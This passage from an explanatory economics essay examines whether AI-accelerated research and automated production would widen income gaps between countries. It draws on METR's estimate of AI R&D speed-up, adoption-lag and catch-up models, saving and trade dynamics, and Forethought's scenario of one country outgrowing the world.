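The argument is a convincing reason to doubt a literal infinity, and so not to take the six-year singularity at face value, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt rapid acceleration. Growth can speed up enormously before generation times reach their floor, and Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

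### What AI companies have observed

The most detailed evidence on actual research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR staff access to internal data for eleven weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

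Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

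Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October 2026. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In a later interview, covered by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer results or using "help" more loosely, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a capability index.

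Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't show that the condition for explosive growth holds. A one-off increase in research effort would also speed up progress for a while. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and comparing two periods can't show whether it will. Test scores don't measure S, the work that software gets out of a given amount of computation, so we can't get a value for β_S from the estimate. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to AI research.

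### Research effort that follows capital

Population growth limits human research effort in the long run, and it differs between countries by only a few percentage points. It does not limit the growth of computing capital in the same way. A country whose stock of research chips doubled every ten months would have about 4,000 times as many after a decade, not counting improvements in the chips or software. A country that relied on human researchers and added 1% a year would have about 10% more of them.

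Ownership matters because it affects how output turns into research capital. The income from research machines goes to their owners, who can spend it on more machines, possibly in another country. The companies that run the machines decide what to research and see the results first. The sum in the explosion condition could therefore be above 1 in a few countries and far below 1 in the rest, even if every country had the same β for each kind of research.

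Aghion and colleagues expected "an increasing degree of divergence worldwide" if poorer countries couldn't afford the machines. They reasoned that countries with advanced AI could use it to imitate frontier technology almost immediately, while the others would have to assign more and more of their human researchers to learning what the machines had found. In the catch-up equation, σ would rise in the countries that need it least, and the others would have to catch up with a frontier whose growth rate was rising.

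## How fast diffusion must be when the frontier accelerates

Suppose that one country, the leader, automates its research while another, the follower, relies on human researchers or copies what the leader discovers. People still produce ordinary goods and services in both countries. The follower can keep pace only if the leader's ideas reach it, and how well it does depends on how they reach it. The two-country figures below are illustrative unless they come from a source.

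### Pooled ideas and research spillovers

If producers everywhere can use any idea at once, as in Jones's common stock, it makes no difference which country automates. Suppose research effort grows 20% a year in the leader and 1% in the follower. The leader's share of the world's research then rises from a tenth to nine tenths in about 23 years. With a β of 3.1, research effort growing 20% a year sustains productivity growth of about 6.5% a year in both countries. If the leader's research meets the condition for explosive growth, productivity explodes in both countries on the same date.

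The follower does much worse if the leader's ideas help only its researchers. In the earlier two-country example, λ was 1, φd was 0 and φf was 0.5. Research effort grew at 4% and 1%, and productivity grew at 6% and 4%. Raising the leader's 4% to 20% changes the steady-growth equations to

g₁ = 20 + 0.5g₂

g₂ = 1 + 0.5g₁

in percentage points. The leader now grows at 27.3% a year and the follower at 14.7%.

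Automating research in the leader more than triples the follower's growth rate without any change in the follower. But the gap between their growth rates permanently widens from 2 to 12.7 percentage points, so the ratio of their productivity levels doubles every five and a half years instead of every 35. To bring the gap back to 2 points, the follower would have to increase its own research effort by 17% a year, which it could hardly do without automating research too.

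If the follower's producers also close 2% of the productivity gap each year, copying again eventually raises their growth to the leader's 27.3%. But the follower ends up with about 7% of the leader's productivity (2/29.3), compared with 25% when the leader grew at 6%. To stay at 25%, its producers would have to close 9.1% of the gap each year (σ = 9.1%).

### A fixed adoption lag

Now let the follower use the technology that was at the frontier D years ago. Its productivity is then smaller than the frontier's by whatever the frontier has gained since, so

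ln(1/a) = growth of the frontier accumulated over the last D years = ∫ g(s) ds, from t−D to t

With constant growth the integral is gD, which gives Nelson and Phelps's formula a = e^(−gD). When growth speeds up, the frontier advances more in D years, so the gap widens even though the follower is still D years behind.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses this arithmetic to ask what a delay in adopting AI would cost developing countries. He compares two versions of the same economy. One receives a boost to growth, b, as soon as the frontier does, and the other receives the same boost D years later. Their ordinary growth cancels out, so the log of the income ratio is the boost accumulated over the last D years. Once both versions have the full boost B, the ratio stops rising at

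e^(BD)

In his central case, frontier growth climbs from 2% to 18% over 15 years, a boost of 16 percentage points, and the lag is 10 years. The ratio ends at e^1.6, or 4.95. His equations give this path for an economy that would otherwise grow at 2.5%:

| Year | Growth without a lag | Growth with a 10-year lag | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
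| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | 1.40 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | 2.66 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 4.40 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

The growth rates are equal again from year 25, so this is level divergence. The delayed economy is still about 2.8 times as rich in year 25 as it would have been without AI.

Keeping the ratio below 1.5 requires a lag of less than about 2.5 years (ln 1.5 divided by 0.16). A smaller boost leaves more time. Latham-Proença allows for the possibility that machines never take over some of the tasks that people do now:

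| Share of human tasks eventually automated | Final frontier growth | Ratio with a 10-year lag | Longest lag that keeps the ratio below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.8 | 7.1 years |
| 75% | 12.1% | 2.7 | 4.0 years |
| 100% | 18% | 5.0 | 2.5 years |

In this model of automated production, growth speeds up because machines do a rising share of all tasks, so adding more machines runs into fewer human bottlenecks. The 18% comes from a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which people eventually invest 56% of output.

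The lag formula contains only the boost and the delay, so it also holds if the growth comes from automated research. With a β of 3.1, a 16-point boost would require raising the annual growth rate of research effort by about 50 percentage points. That is a large increase, but a stock of chips that doubles every ten months grows at a continuous rate of 83% a year. If chips could do all the research, a leader could sustain the boost for as long as it kept adding chips at that pace.

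### What happens after the boost arrives

Latham-Proença describes four possible outcomes. If growth stays high everywhere, the ratio stays at about five. If the boost fades, the follower grows faster than the frontier for a while and catches up, because the last D years eventually contain none of the boost. If the boost keeps increasing, so does the gap. In the fourth case, developing countries grow faster than the frontier, and the gap closes while growth is still high.

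He thinks the last outcome would require growth to come from nonrival ideas that anyone can copy. In his model, growth comes from machines, and he notes that "owned capital comes with a price tag and a shipping delay". Countries that automate research but not production would be closer to meeting his condition, since the leader gains mostly ideas. Even then, the follower would have to shorten its lag, because a country that copies everything exactly ten years late never gains on a leader whose growth stays high.

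Growth rates are equal at the end of his scenario because he assumes the follower eventually receives the same boost. Suppose instead that the frontier automates all its tasks and the follower only 75%. By his formula, the follower's boost is then 10.1 points instead of 16, and the income ratio doubles every 12 years without limit. Latham-Proença says a permanent shortfall of this kind can't be expressed as a lag.

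History gives some reason to expect a widening gap. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the post for which Latham-Proença wrote his note. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that assuming a fixed lag is too hopeful, because many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. Latham-Proença agrees that it probably is.

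He lists other limits too. He chose the share of automated tasks as a scenario, not an estimate, and he took the 18% from someone else's simulation. The model has no trade, migration or movement of capital between countries. Its lag is based on technologies with ordinary payoffs. A country might adopt faster if the reward were much larger, unless it lacked the power, skills or foreign currency. He calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". The dependence on boost multiplied by lag is more robust because it follows from the definition of a lag.

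### A frontier that explodes

With explosive growth there is no final boost for the follower to catch up with. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

for a country's total output after AI automates both research and production. If countries don't trade or share technology, the one that starts with more output grows faster. Suppose the leader reaches infinity in 50 years. A country that starts with half as much output has a third of the leader's after 25 years and a sixth after 40. In this equation growth depends only on current output, so the smaller country retraces the leader's path exactly 50 years later. Two isolated countries that obey the same law of growth therefore behave like a frontier and a follower with a fixed lag.

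To see what diffusion can do about it, let the frontier's productivity be

A = (T−t)^(−γ)

where T is the date of the explosion and γ is a positive constant. The growth rate is γ/(T−t), so it doubles each time the remaining period halves. A follower with a fixed lag D has relative productivity

a = [(T−t) / (T−t+D)]^γ

which falls to zero as t approaches T, however short the lag is. With γ = 1 and a one-year lag, a is 0.91 ten years before the explosion, 0.5 one year before and 0.08 one month before. The follower's own growth is then approaching 100% a year, but the frontier's is approaching infinity.

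A constant catch-up rate fails as well. The steady-state formula a* = σ/(σ+g) becomes

a* = σ(T−t) / [σ(T−t) + γ]

and this also goes to zero. Actual relative productivity trails the falling target but ends up in the same place. The ground that the follower gains, σ(1−a), can never be more than σ, while the ground it loses, ag, grows until a is close to zero.

For a to stay constant, the follower still needs σ = ga/(1−a), so its catch-up rate must grow without limit as g does. The table uses γ = 1. In the fourth column, the follower starts at the steady state for 5% frontier growth and keeps σ at 10%.

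| Years before the explosion | Frontier growth | a with a 1-year lag | a with σ at 10% | σ that holds a at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 400% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 400% |

To hold its position at 0.5 by shortening its lag, a follower would have to keep the lag equal to the time left before the explosion. The lag would need to be ten years when the explosion is ten years away, and three months when it is three months away.

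Linear catch-up guaranteed equal growth rates when the frontier grew steadily, but it doesn't when the frontier accelerates. One year before the explosion, the follower in the fourth column grows at about 40% a year and the frontier at 100%. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, analyse several barriers that slow adoption, such as poor management and a lack of credit, and find that they widen a country's distance to the frontier but leave its long-run growth rate equal to the frontier's. Such a result requires frontier growth to settle down eventually.

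Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, proposes the same linear equation for a country that imports AI instead of building it. In his version, σ is a diffusion speed multiplied by the country's openness to trade or its capacity to absorb technology. Neither openness nor absorptive capacity can plausibly rise without limit, so the diffusion speed would have to rise without limit for σ to do so.

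Research spillovers alone help the follower even less. With φd at 0, φf at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the follower's annual gain in productivity is proportional to the square root of the leader's productivity. If γ is below 2, those gains add up to a finite amount by date T, so the follower's productivity is still finite when the leader's becomes infinite.

### When growth has a ceiling

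If the frontier's growth rate rises to a peak and stays there, as Ord's argument implies, the formulas for a steady frontier apply again, with the peak rate in place of g. Under linear catch-up or a fixed lag, the follower eventually grows as fast as the frontier, so the remaining question is how far behind it is by then.

With a fixed lag, the ratio of the leader's productivity to the follower's settles at e raised to the peak growth rate times the lag. If growth peaks at 100% a year, a one-year lag leaves the leader 2.7 times as productive as the follower. A three-year lag leaves it 20 times as productive. A ten-year lag leaves it 22,000 times as productive, a gap so large that it matters little to the follower whether the divergence is in levels or in growth rates.

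The ratio gets that high only if the peak lasts at least as long as the lag. Suppose the leader's productivity rises tenfold in two years and then grows slowly again. A follower with a ten-year lag falls about ten times further behind, stays there for eight years and then catches up. Forethought similarly expects other countries to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless the leader has used its advantage to seize something others can't copy, such as most of the resources in space.

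*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) combines accelerating progress with fast diffusion in a model of AI development. Two countries advance along a scale that runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers the first half of the scale in 15 months and the second half in 3, because better AI speeds up research. The follower starts six months behind. It does some research of its own, but 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month.

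A catch-up rate of 10.6% a month is far higher than any in the growth literature, where Howitt, for example, used 3.6% a year. Even at that rate, if both countries go at full speed in Gan's model, the follower is only at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1. The capability gap grows from 0.06 to 0.64, but the lag shortens from six months to about five, so an observer who measured only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

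Gan's numbers are illustrative. He derived the diffusion rate from a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, leaving the follower to rely more on its own slower research. The scale measures capability, not output, so these gaps don't translate directly into incomes.

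### Whether AI speeds up its own adoption

So far the lag and the catch-up rate have not depended on what happens at the frontier. But AI may also help countries adopt technology, including AI. Latham-Proença derives the lag from firms' costs, so we can see when this would happen.

A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine costs less than a worker. The cost of a machine for a given task is ωκe^(−λt). Here κ measures how hard the task is to automate, and ω covers everything that makes machines expensive in a particular country, such as high interest rates or unreliable electricity. The symbol λ, which earlier stood for duplication in research, is here the rate at which machine costs fall. If c is the cost of having a worker do the task, the firm switches when ωκe^(−λt) = c, which is at date

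t = (1/λ) ln(ωκ/c)

Subtracting the frontier's date from the poorer country's gives the lag:

D = (1/λ) ln(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is the ratio ω/c in the poorer country divided by the same ratio at the frontier. The difficulty of the task, κ, drops out, so automation of every task reaches the poorer country with the same delay. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poorer country and the cost of machines halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. At the same halving time, a lag below 2.5 years would require a disadvantage below 1.8.

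Cheap labour is one source of the disadvantage. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle with it saves the employer $15,000, while replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe costs the employer an extra $48,000. The relevant comparison is the cost of the work done, which differs less between the two places than wages do because output per worker also differs.

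If AI makes machine costs fall faster, λ rises and the lag shortens. If costs halve every year and a half instead of every three years, the ten-year lag falls to five. The frontier's takeoff also shortens, from 15 years to 7.5, because machines become competitive at successive tasks twice as fast. Latham-Proença shows that the ratio of the lag to the length of the takeoff doesn't depend on λ. A very fast takeoff with a very long lag is therefore hard to justify in his model, unless the cost disadvantage is huge.

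How this affects the income gap depends on the peak growth rate. If the boost stays at 16 points, halving the lag reduces the final ratio from 4.95 to 2.2. But if the faster fall in costs also doubles the boost, growth times lag is unchanged and the ratio stays at 4.95. AI that speeds up adoption narrows the gap only if it cuts the lag by a larger factor than it raises frontier growth. The lag has to shrink ninefold to offset a rise in growth from 2% to 18%.

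The best evidence for cuts of that size comes from software. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents rebuild digital products by studying the finished version. Enthusiasts once spent nearly two years reconstructing the code of a *Legend of Zelda* game, while in 2026 a single developer with AI agents did the same for a *Call of Duty* game in about three months. Volunteers needed 15 years to produce version 1.0 of Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems. An AI-assisted imitation of Photoshop rendered 146 of 170 test files correctly after about two weeks, though by the project's own estimate it was only 25–35% ready for daily professional use. On one benchmark, a model released in 2026 fully reverse-engineered 57% of the programs for about $13.50 each.

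These comparisons are rough because the products differ, but a fall from two years to three months is an eightfold cut. The cases also favour fast copying. As Mandel and colleagues note, agents do best when they get quick, verifiable feedback, and anyone copying a program can run the original to check the result, whereas a firm copying a chemical process can't test each attempt so cheaply.

AI can also help people use techniques that are new to them. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) finds that programmers who use generative AI try more unfamiliar libraries (packages of ready-made code) and produce combinations of libraries that nobody had used before, so the same tool speeds up both adoption and invention. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can benefit from low-cost AI tools without building the largest models, but that they have to adapt the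 tools to local languages, data and institutions. In Coefficient Giving's example, a Nigerian firm that lacks the engineers to run a chemical plant might get the missing expertise from an AI model.

Forethought expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so an American AI company would earn more by directing production in a country like Germany than by operating only at home. If several such companies competed, German firms might keep much of the gain, and the new machines would be in Germany. Forethought holds this view tentatively and assumes that the leader doesn't make a determined effort to block diffusion.

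Copying could also slow down. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that leaks and spying depend on people who know secrets. A company whose AI systems do all the research may have no such people, and it may find it easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to keep everyone in an industry from talking. This applies more to research methods than to products, which the company has to release to sell them.

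Governments may also slow diffusion. *AI in a Fragmenting World* argues that geopolitical fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs and restricting flows of technology and data. Firms also seem to follow their domestic competitors. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, find that when a firm expects the share of domestic peers investing in AI to be one percentage point higher, its own expected investment rate rises by 0.57 points. They find no statistically significant effect from foreign peers. Because investment plans are an early step in adoption, this shows that foreign peers give firms little encouragement to invest, not that firms are unable to use foreign ideas.

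The more basic obstacle is that a country can have a technology without producing more with it. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, predicts that poorer countries will gain from knowledge transferred from abroad, but lists poor digital infrastructure, low skills and a lack of finance among the barriers. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, distinguish a frontier shift, which expands what is possible, from a diffusion shift, which changes who moves towards it. In their examples, mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala because they solved the specific problem of finding out where fish would sell for most, while tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops.

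Imam and Temple find that countries stay in the lowest of four productivity groups for an average of 44 years, compared with 32 years in the lowest group for schooling and 16 in the lowest group for capital. Countries evidently find it easier to accumulate machines and education than to become productive with them. In an illustrative scenario where AI helps countries at all levels to move up, the average stay in the lowest productivity group falls to 28.6 years. In another, where AI mainly helps countries that already have strong skills, it rises to 58.8 years. Imam and Temple chose how much AI would help, so the scenarios aren't evidence of which outcome is more likely. Even the shorter stay is nearly twice as long as a 15-year takeoff.

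These two bodies of evidence concern different parts of the lag. AI clearly shortens the time it takes to learn how a product works, at least for software, but no comparable change has yet appeared in financing, construction or reorganisation. The total lag is the sum of these parts, so it can't be shorter than the slowest one. If a ten-year lag consists of four years of learning and six of building and reorganising, instant learning would still leave six years, and a 16-point boost would still make the income ratio 2.6.

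## Saving, trade and size when production is automated too

If machines did all the work, a country might fall behind for ever even if it could copy every idea at once. In most of the models so far, people still produce ordinary goods, so each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last, and a higher saving rate raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, the returns to extra machines would no longer diminish and saving rates would affect growth permanently.

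### How saving comes to determine growth

With fully automated production, output is proportional to the capital stock K:

Y = qAK

A is productivity, as before, and q turns it into output per unit of capital. If qA is 0.5, two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year. A country invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, so

dK/dt = sqAK − δK

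Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the capital stock, which is also the growth rate of output as long as A is constant:

growth rate = sqA − δ

Suppose two countries have identical ideas, with qA at 0.5 and δ at 5%. The one that saves 30% of its output grows at 10% a year, and the one that saves 20% grows at 5%. If they start with equal output, the first produces 3.5 times as much as the second after 25 years and 12 times as much after 50. In an economy that needs workers, with capital's share of income at a third, the same saving rates would make the first country only about 22% richer in the long run, and the two would then grow at the same rate.

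Better ideas widen the gap in growth rates, even if both countries get them at the same time. If a discovery doubles qA to 1, growth rises to 25% in the first country and 15% in the second, so the difference doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points.

When people do the work, a constant gap in productivity leaves a country with lower output but the same growth rate. With self-replicating machines, the gap also lowers its growth rate. For example, a country that saves 30% of its output might have three quarters of the frontier's productivity, the steady state that Howitt's formula gives when σ is 6% and g is 2%. Its machines produce less, so it adds to them more slowly. If qA is 0.5 on the frontier, the country's capital stock grows at 6.25% a year and the frontier's at 10%. The country would have to save 40% of its output to keep up.

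The size of any of these differences would depend on more than saving. Coefficient Giving notes that this kind of feedback makes a large takeoff possible, but that the takeoff's size also depends on depreciation and on whether land, energy or materials run short.

### Whether saving rates would converge

With automated production, the thousandth machine earns as much as the first, so no falling return discourages the most eager savers from investing more.

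Trammell and Korinek point out that the return on machines would set the interest rate, and that people may respond to a higher interest rate by saving either more or less. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital. People who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so this shift would raise saving, but some models assume that retirees hold most of the capital and spend it. Countries differ in their age structure, taxes and distribution of wealth, so there is no obvious reason for their saving rates to become equal. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies once AI can do all human work. One way they might is by imposing a high saving rate.

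Allowing people to invest abroad would change where machines are located but not who gets richer. If machines earn the same return everywhere, the wealth of people who save 30% grows at 10% a year wherever they invest. A country with low saving could still have many factories, but foreigners would own a rising share of them.

Poor countries would also lose an advantage they have now. A country with few machines per worker can get a lot of extra output from each new machine, so local savers and foreign investors have a reason to build there. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation removes this main source of catch-up growth, in which imported capital and know-how make underused workers more productive. In the equation above, a country that starts with a tenth of another's machines and saves the same share of its output will always have a tenth as many.

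Partial automation would leave some of the difference. In one case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can build machines without human help, but producing consumer goods takes both people and machines. If capital's exponent in producing those goods is a third, consumption grows a third as fast as the capital stock. Consumption in the two example countries would then grow by 3.3% and 1.7% a year, and the gap would still widen without limit.

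Scarce land or minerals could restore diminishing returns. If natural resources receive 5% of income and machines receive the rest, Trammell and Korinek's formula puts long-run growth at 20 times the growth rate of A, and all countries reach it whatever their saving rates. They regard 5% as an upper limit on the resource share today. But returns would diminish so slowly that countries growing at the same rate could still have very different incomes. With A growing at 1% a year, a country that saves 30% would end up about 2,200 times as rich as one that saves 20% (1.5 to the power of 19). With 5% depreciation, half of the adjustment would take about 55 years.

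### Falling export prices as a brake

Trade can equalise growth rates even if no ideas cross borders and there are no diminishing returns to machines. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, model trade between countries in which capital is the only factor of production. Each country would grow at its own rate without trade. Each makes its own set of products, which firms everywhere use as parts for consumer goods and machines.

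A country that accumulates capital faster than the others produces more of its own products. Foreigners buy the extra output only at a lower price, so the country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports) worsen. Its exports then pay for fewer of the imported parts it needs to build machines, so the same saving rate adds fewer machines and growth slows. The other countries grow faster because they sell their products to a richer customer at better prices.

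In the notation used here, with fixed saving rates, a country's capital grows at

sqA p^τ − δ

where p is its terms of trade and τ is the share of traded parts in production. The terms of trade depend on its income relative to the rest of the world, y, and on the number of products it makes, μ:

p is proportional to (μ/y)^(1/(ε−1))

The elasticity ε measures how easily buyers can replace one country's products with another's. When ε is 2.6, the value Acemoglu and Ventura use, a country that doubles its relative income without adding products must sell its exports at prices about 35% lower.

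For the two countries in the example to grow at the same rate, s p^τ has to be the same in both. Acemoglu and Ventura set τ to 0.3, roughly the share of exports in the output of most rich countries. The country that saves 30% must then sell its exports at about a quarter of the other country's export price, which happens when it is 8.7 times as rich. Differences in saving again affect levels and not long-run growth, but they affect levels much more than in an economy with ordinary diminishing returns. Acemoglu and Ventura acknowledge that their model implies larger income differences than the data show, and suggest that falling export prices work alongside technological catch-up or diminishing returns in production.

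### How much specialisation this requires

Any amount of trade eventually equalises growth rates, provided that countries make different things. If buyers considered all countries' products perfect substitutes, a country that accumulated faster could sell as much as it liked at the world price, and falling export prices would never slow its growth. Export prices also don't fall if a country adds new products as fast as its income grows, because it then never has to sell more of any one product.

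Estimates of ε for particular industries mostly lie between 2 and 10. The table applies the model's formulas to the countries that save 30% and 20%, with τ = 0.3. The last column uses Acemoglu and Ventura's baseline values for growth, patience and depreciation.

| Elasticity ε | Long-run income ratio | Time for half of any adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 46 years |
| 2.6 | 8.7 | 60 years |
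| 5 | 220 | 116 years |
| 10 | 190,000 | 231 years |

Growth rates become equal in every row, but in the last two rows the country that saves less is so far behind by then that equal growth hardly matters.

### The evidence on export prices

Acemoglu and Ventura look for the effect in data on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. In a simple comparison, growth is unrelated to changes in the terms of trade. That doesn't refute the theory, because countries can also grow by improving their technology or adding products, which raises what foreigners will pay. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore had to isolate growth that came from accumulating capital.

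They used the fact that countries with low incomes for their levels of schooling and life expectancy tend to grow faster as they build up capital. Comparing countries by the growth this predicts, they found that one extra percentage point of annual growth goes with a fall of about 0.6 points a year in the terms of trade. An earlier working paper by Acemoglu and Ventura put the fall at 0.7 points. The published figure implies the elasticity of about 2.6.

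The standard error is 0.27, so a conventional 95% range for ε runs from about 1.9 to 14, which covers every row of the table. Without the five OPEC countries in the sample, the estimate is almost the same but no longer significant at the 5% level. The method also assumes that a country's initial income affects its terms of trade only through later growth. If poor countries were also improving their technology, the true price effect would be larger than the estimate. The economists call their evidence preliminary and advise treating it with caution. It makes the effect plausible but is too imprecise to show how far apart countries would end up.

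### Whether the brake survives full automation

In the basic model, each country's set of products is fixed. Acemoglu and Ventura also present a version that explains why a growing country might not make more kinds of products. In this version, all firms know how to make every product, but starting production of a new one takes a worker. As the country gets richer, wages rise in proportion to income, and so does the cost of starting a new product. The number of products therefore stays the same, and extra capital goes into making more of each.

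This explanation depends on a scarce input that machines can't replace. If a machine could do the worker's job, the cost of starting a new product would no longer rise with wages, and the number of products could grow as fast as the capital stock. The country would then expand by making new products instead of selling more of the old ones at lower prices, so its terms of trade would hold steady and growth would again depend on its saving rate. Acemoglu and Ventura chose to tie the start-up cost fully to wages partly because the world growth rate would otherwise rise over time and eventually become infinite.

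General-purpose factories would also weaken the effect of falling export prices on growth. If automated countries could all make the same products equally well, buyers would switch easily between their exports and ε would rise. Falling export prices could therefore keep growth rates together during partial automation, when people still set up new lines of business, but probably not after machines can do everything. Some specialisation would remain where it depends on local minerals, or on services that people want from other people, such as childcare and live sport. The prices of these products would slow the countries that accumulate fastest only if the products made up a large enough part of trade.

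### When larger economies grow faster

In the equation with self-replicating machines, a small economy grows as fast as a large one if it has the same ideas and saves the same share of output. If output also funds automated research, the larger economy grows faster because it can fund more research. Forethought's equation for this case is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which gives a growth rate of kY at any moment. The table applies it, with k = 0.01, to the earlier example of two isolated countries, one of which starts with twice the other's output.

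| Year | Larger country's output | Growth | Smaller country's output | Growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

The leader can pull far ahead even if growth stays finite. Forethought gives the example of a country whose output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much.

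Forethought asks whether a country could use this process to come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, and considers several objections.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Countries that trade with one another grow as one large economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it cut itself off while the rest of the world kept trading, with starting outputs of 1 and 3 and the same k. The American share would fall from 25% to 10% over 25 years. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

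Forethought thinks that a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States increased its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 72%. The same increase would raise China's share from 20% to two thirds. The analogy is loose, because Britain started from a tiny base and took four centuries. The United States and its main allies together already produce about half of world output, but the bloc has that share only if all of them stay in it.

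No country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips, for example, passes through many countries, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that are hard to replace. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss. If cutting off trade reduced output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would be unchanged and it would still outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

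The reply assumes that everyone loses equally, but a leader that lacked a crucial input could lose far more than its rivals. In the equation, cutting the leader's output from 2 to 0.67 also delays its explosion from year 50 to year 150, unless it quickly recovers the lost production. Forethought expects a fast recovery because it imagines an economy that already doubles in a year or less.

A successful bloc might also split. If 51 out of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Forethought considers this objection weaker when a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or when the bloc is a single country whose government can stop a faction from breaking away.

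### Whether copying would keep pace

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the claim that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The country's own companies would spread its technology by selling it abroad. Buyers can take a robot apart, and even a description of what a new AI system does can help rivals reproduce it. To prevent this, the government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer for a time. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country could still outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

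Critics of this conclusion think that copying would fail by default if one country were far ahead in automated research. They argue that engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a foreign product, even if the leader were advancing a hundred times as fast as today, so their copy would be obsolete by the time they finished. The critics also expect automated research to leak less.

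Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, replies that faster research should bring faster copying. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, so if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much. He also doubts that spies and hackers account for much diffusion compared with products on sale and published results.

Much of the disagreement is about which AI the followers can use. Followers with AI as good as the leader's could shorten their adoption lag as fast as frontier growth rose, while those with only human engineers would keep about the same lag. Davidson accepts that in a very fast takeoff, being six months behind could be like having a thousand times fewer researchers, who were also slower and less able. But he expects software improvements to run out at some point, after which followers could catch up in AI while the slower work of building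 factories and robots continued. His critics expect the software and building phases to overlap, which would give the leader time to turn its advantage in software into an advantage in machines.

Other countries would have some bargaining power in the meantime. A company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits from combining its knowledge with the leader's AI, or wait a few months for a second AI supplier. Governments could tax machines on their own territory, even if foreigners owned them. Critics answer that a leader with much more capable AI could find ways around any single supplier such as ASML. Neither side has evidence from a comparable takeoff, but it would be useful to measure how far other countries' AI systems are behind the leader's and on what terms those countries can use the leader's systems.

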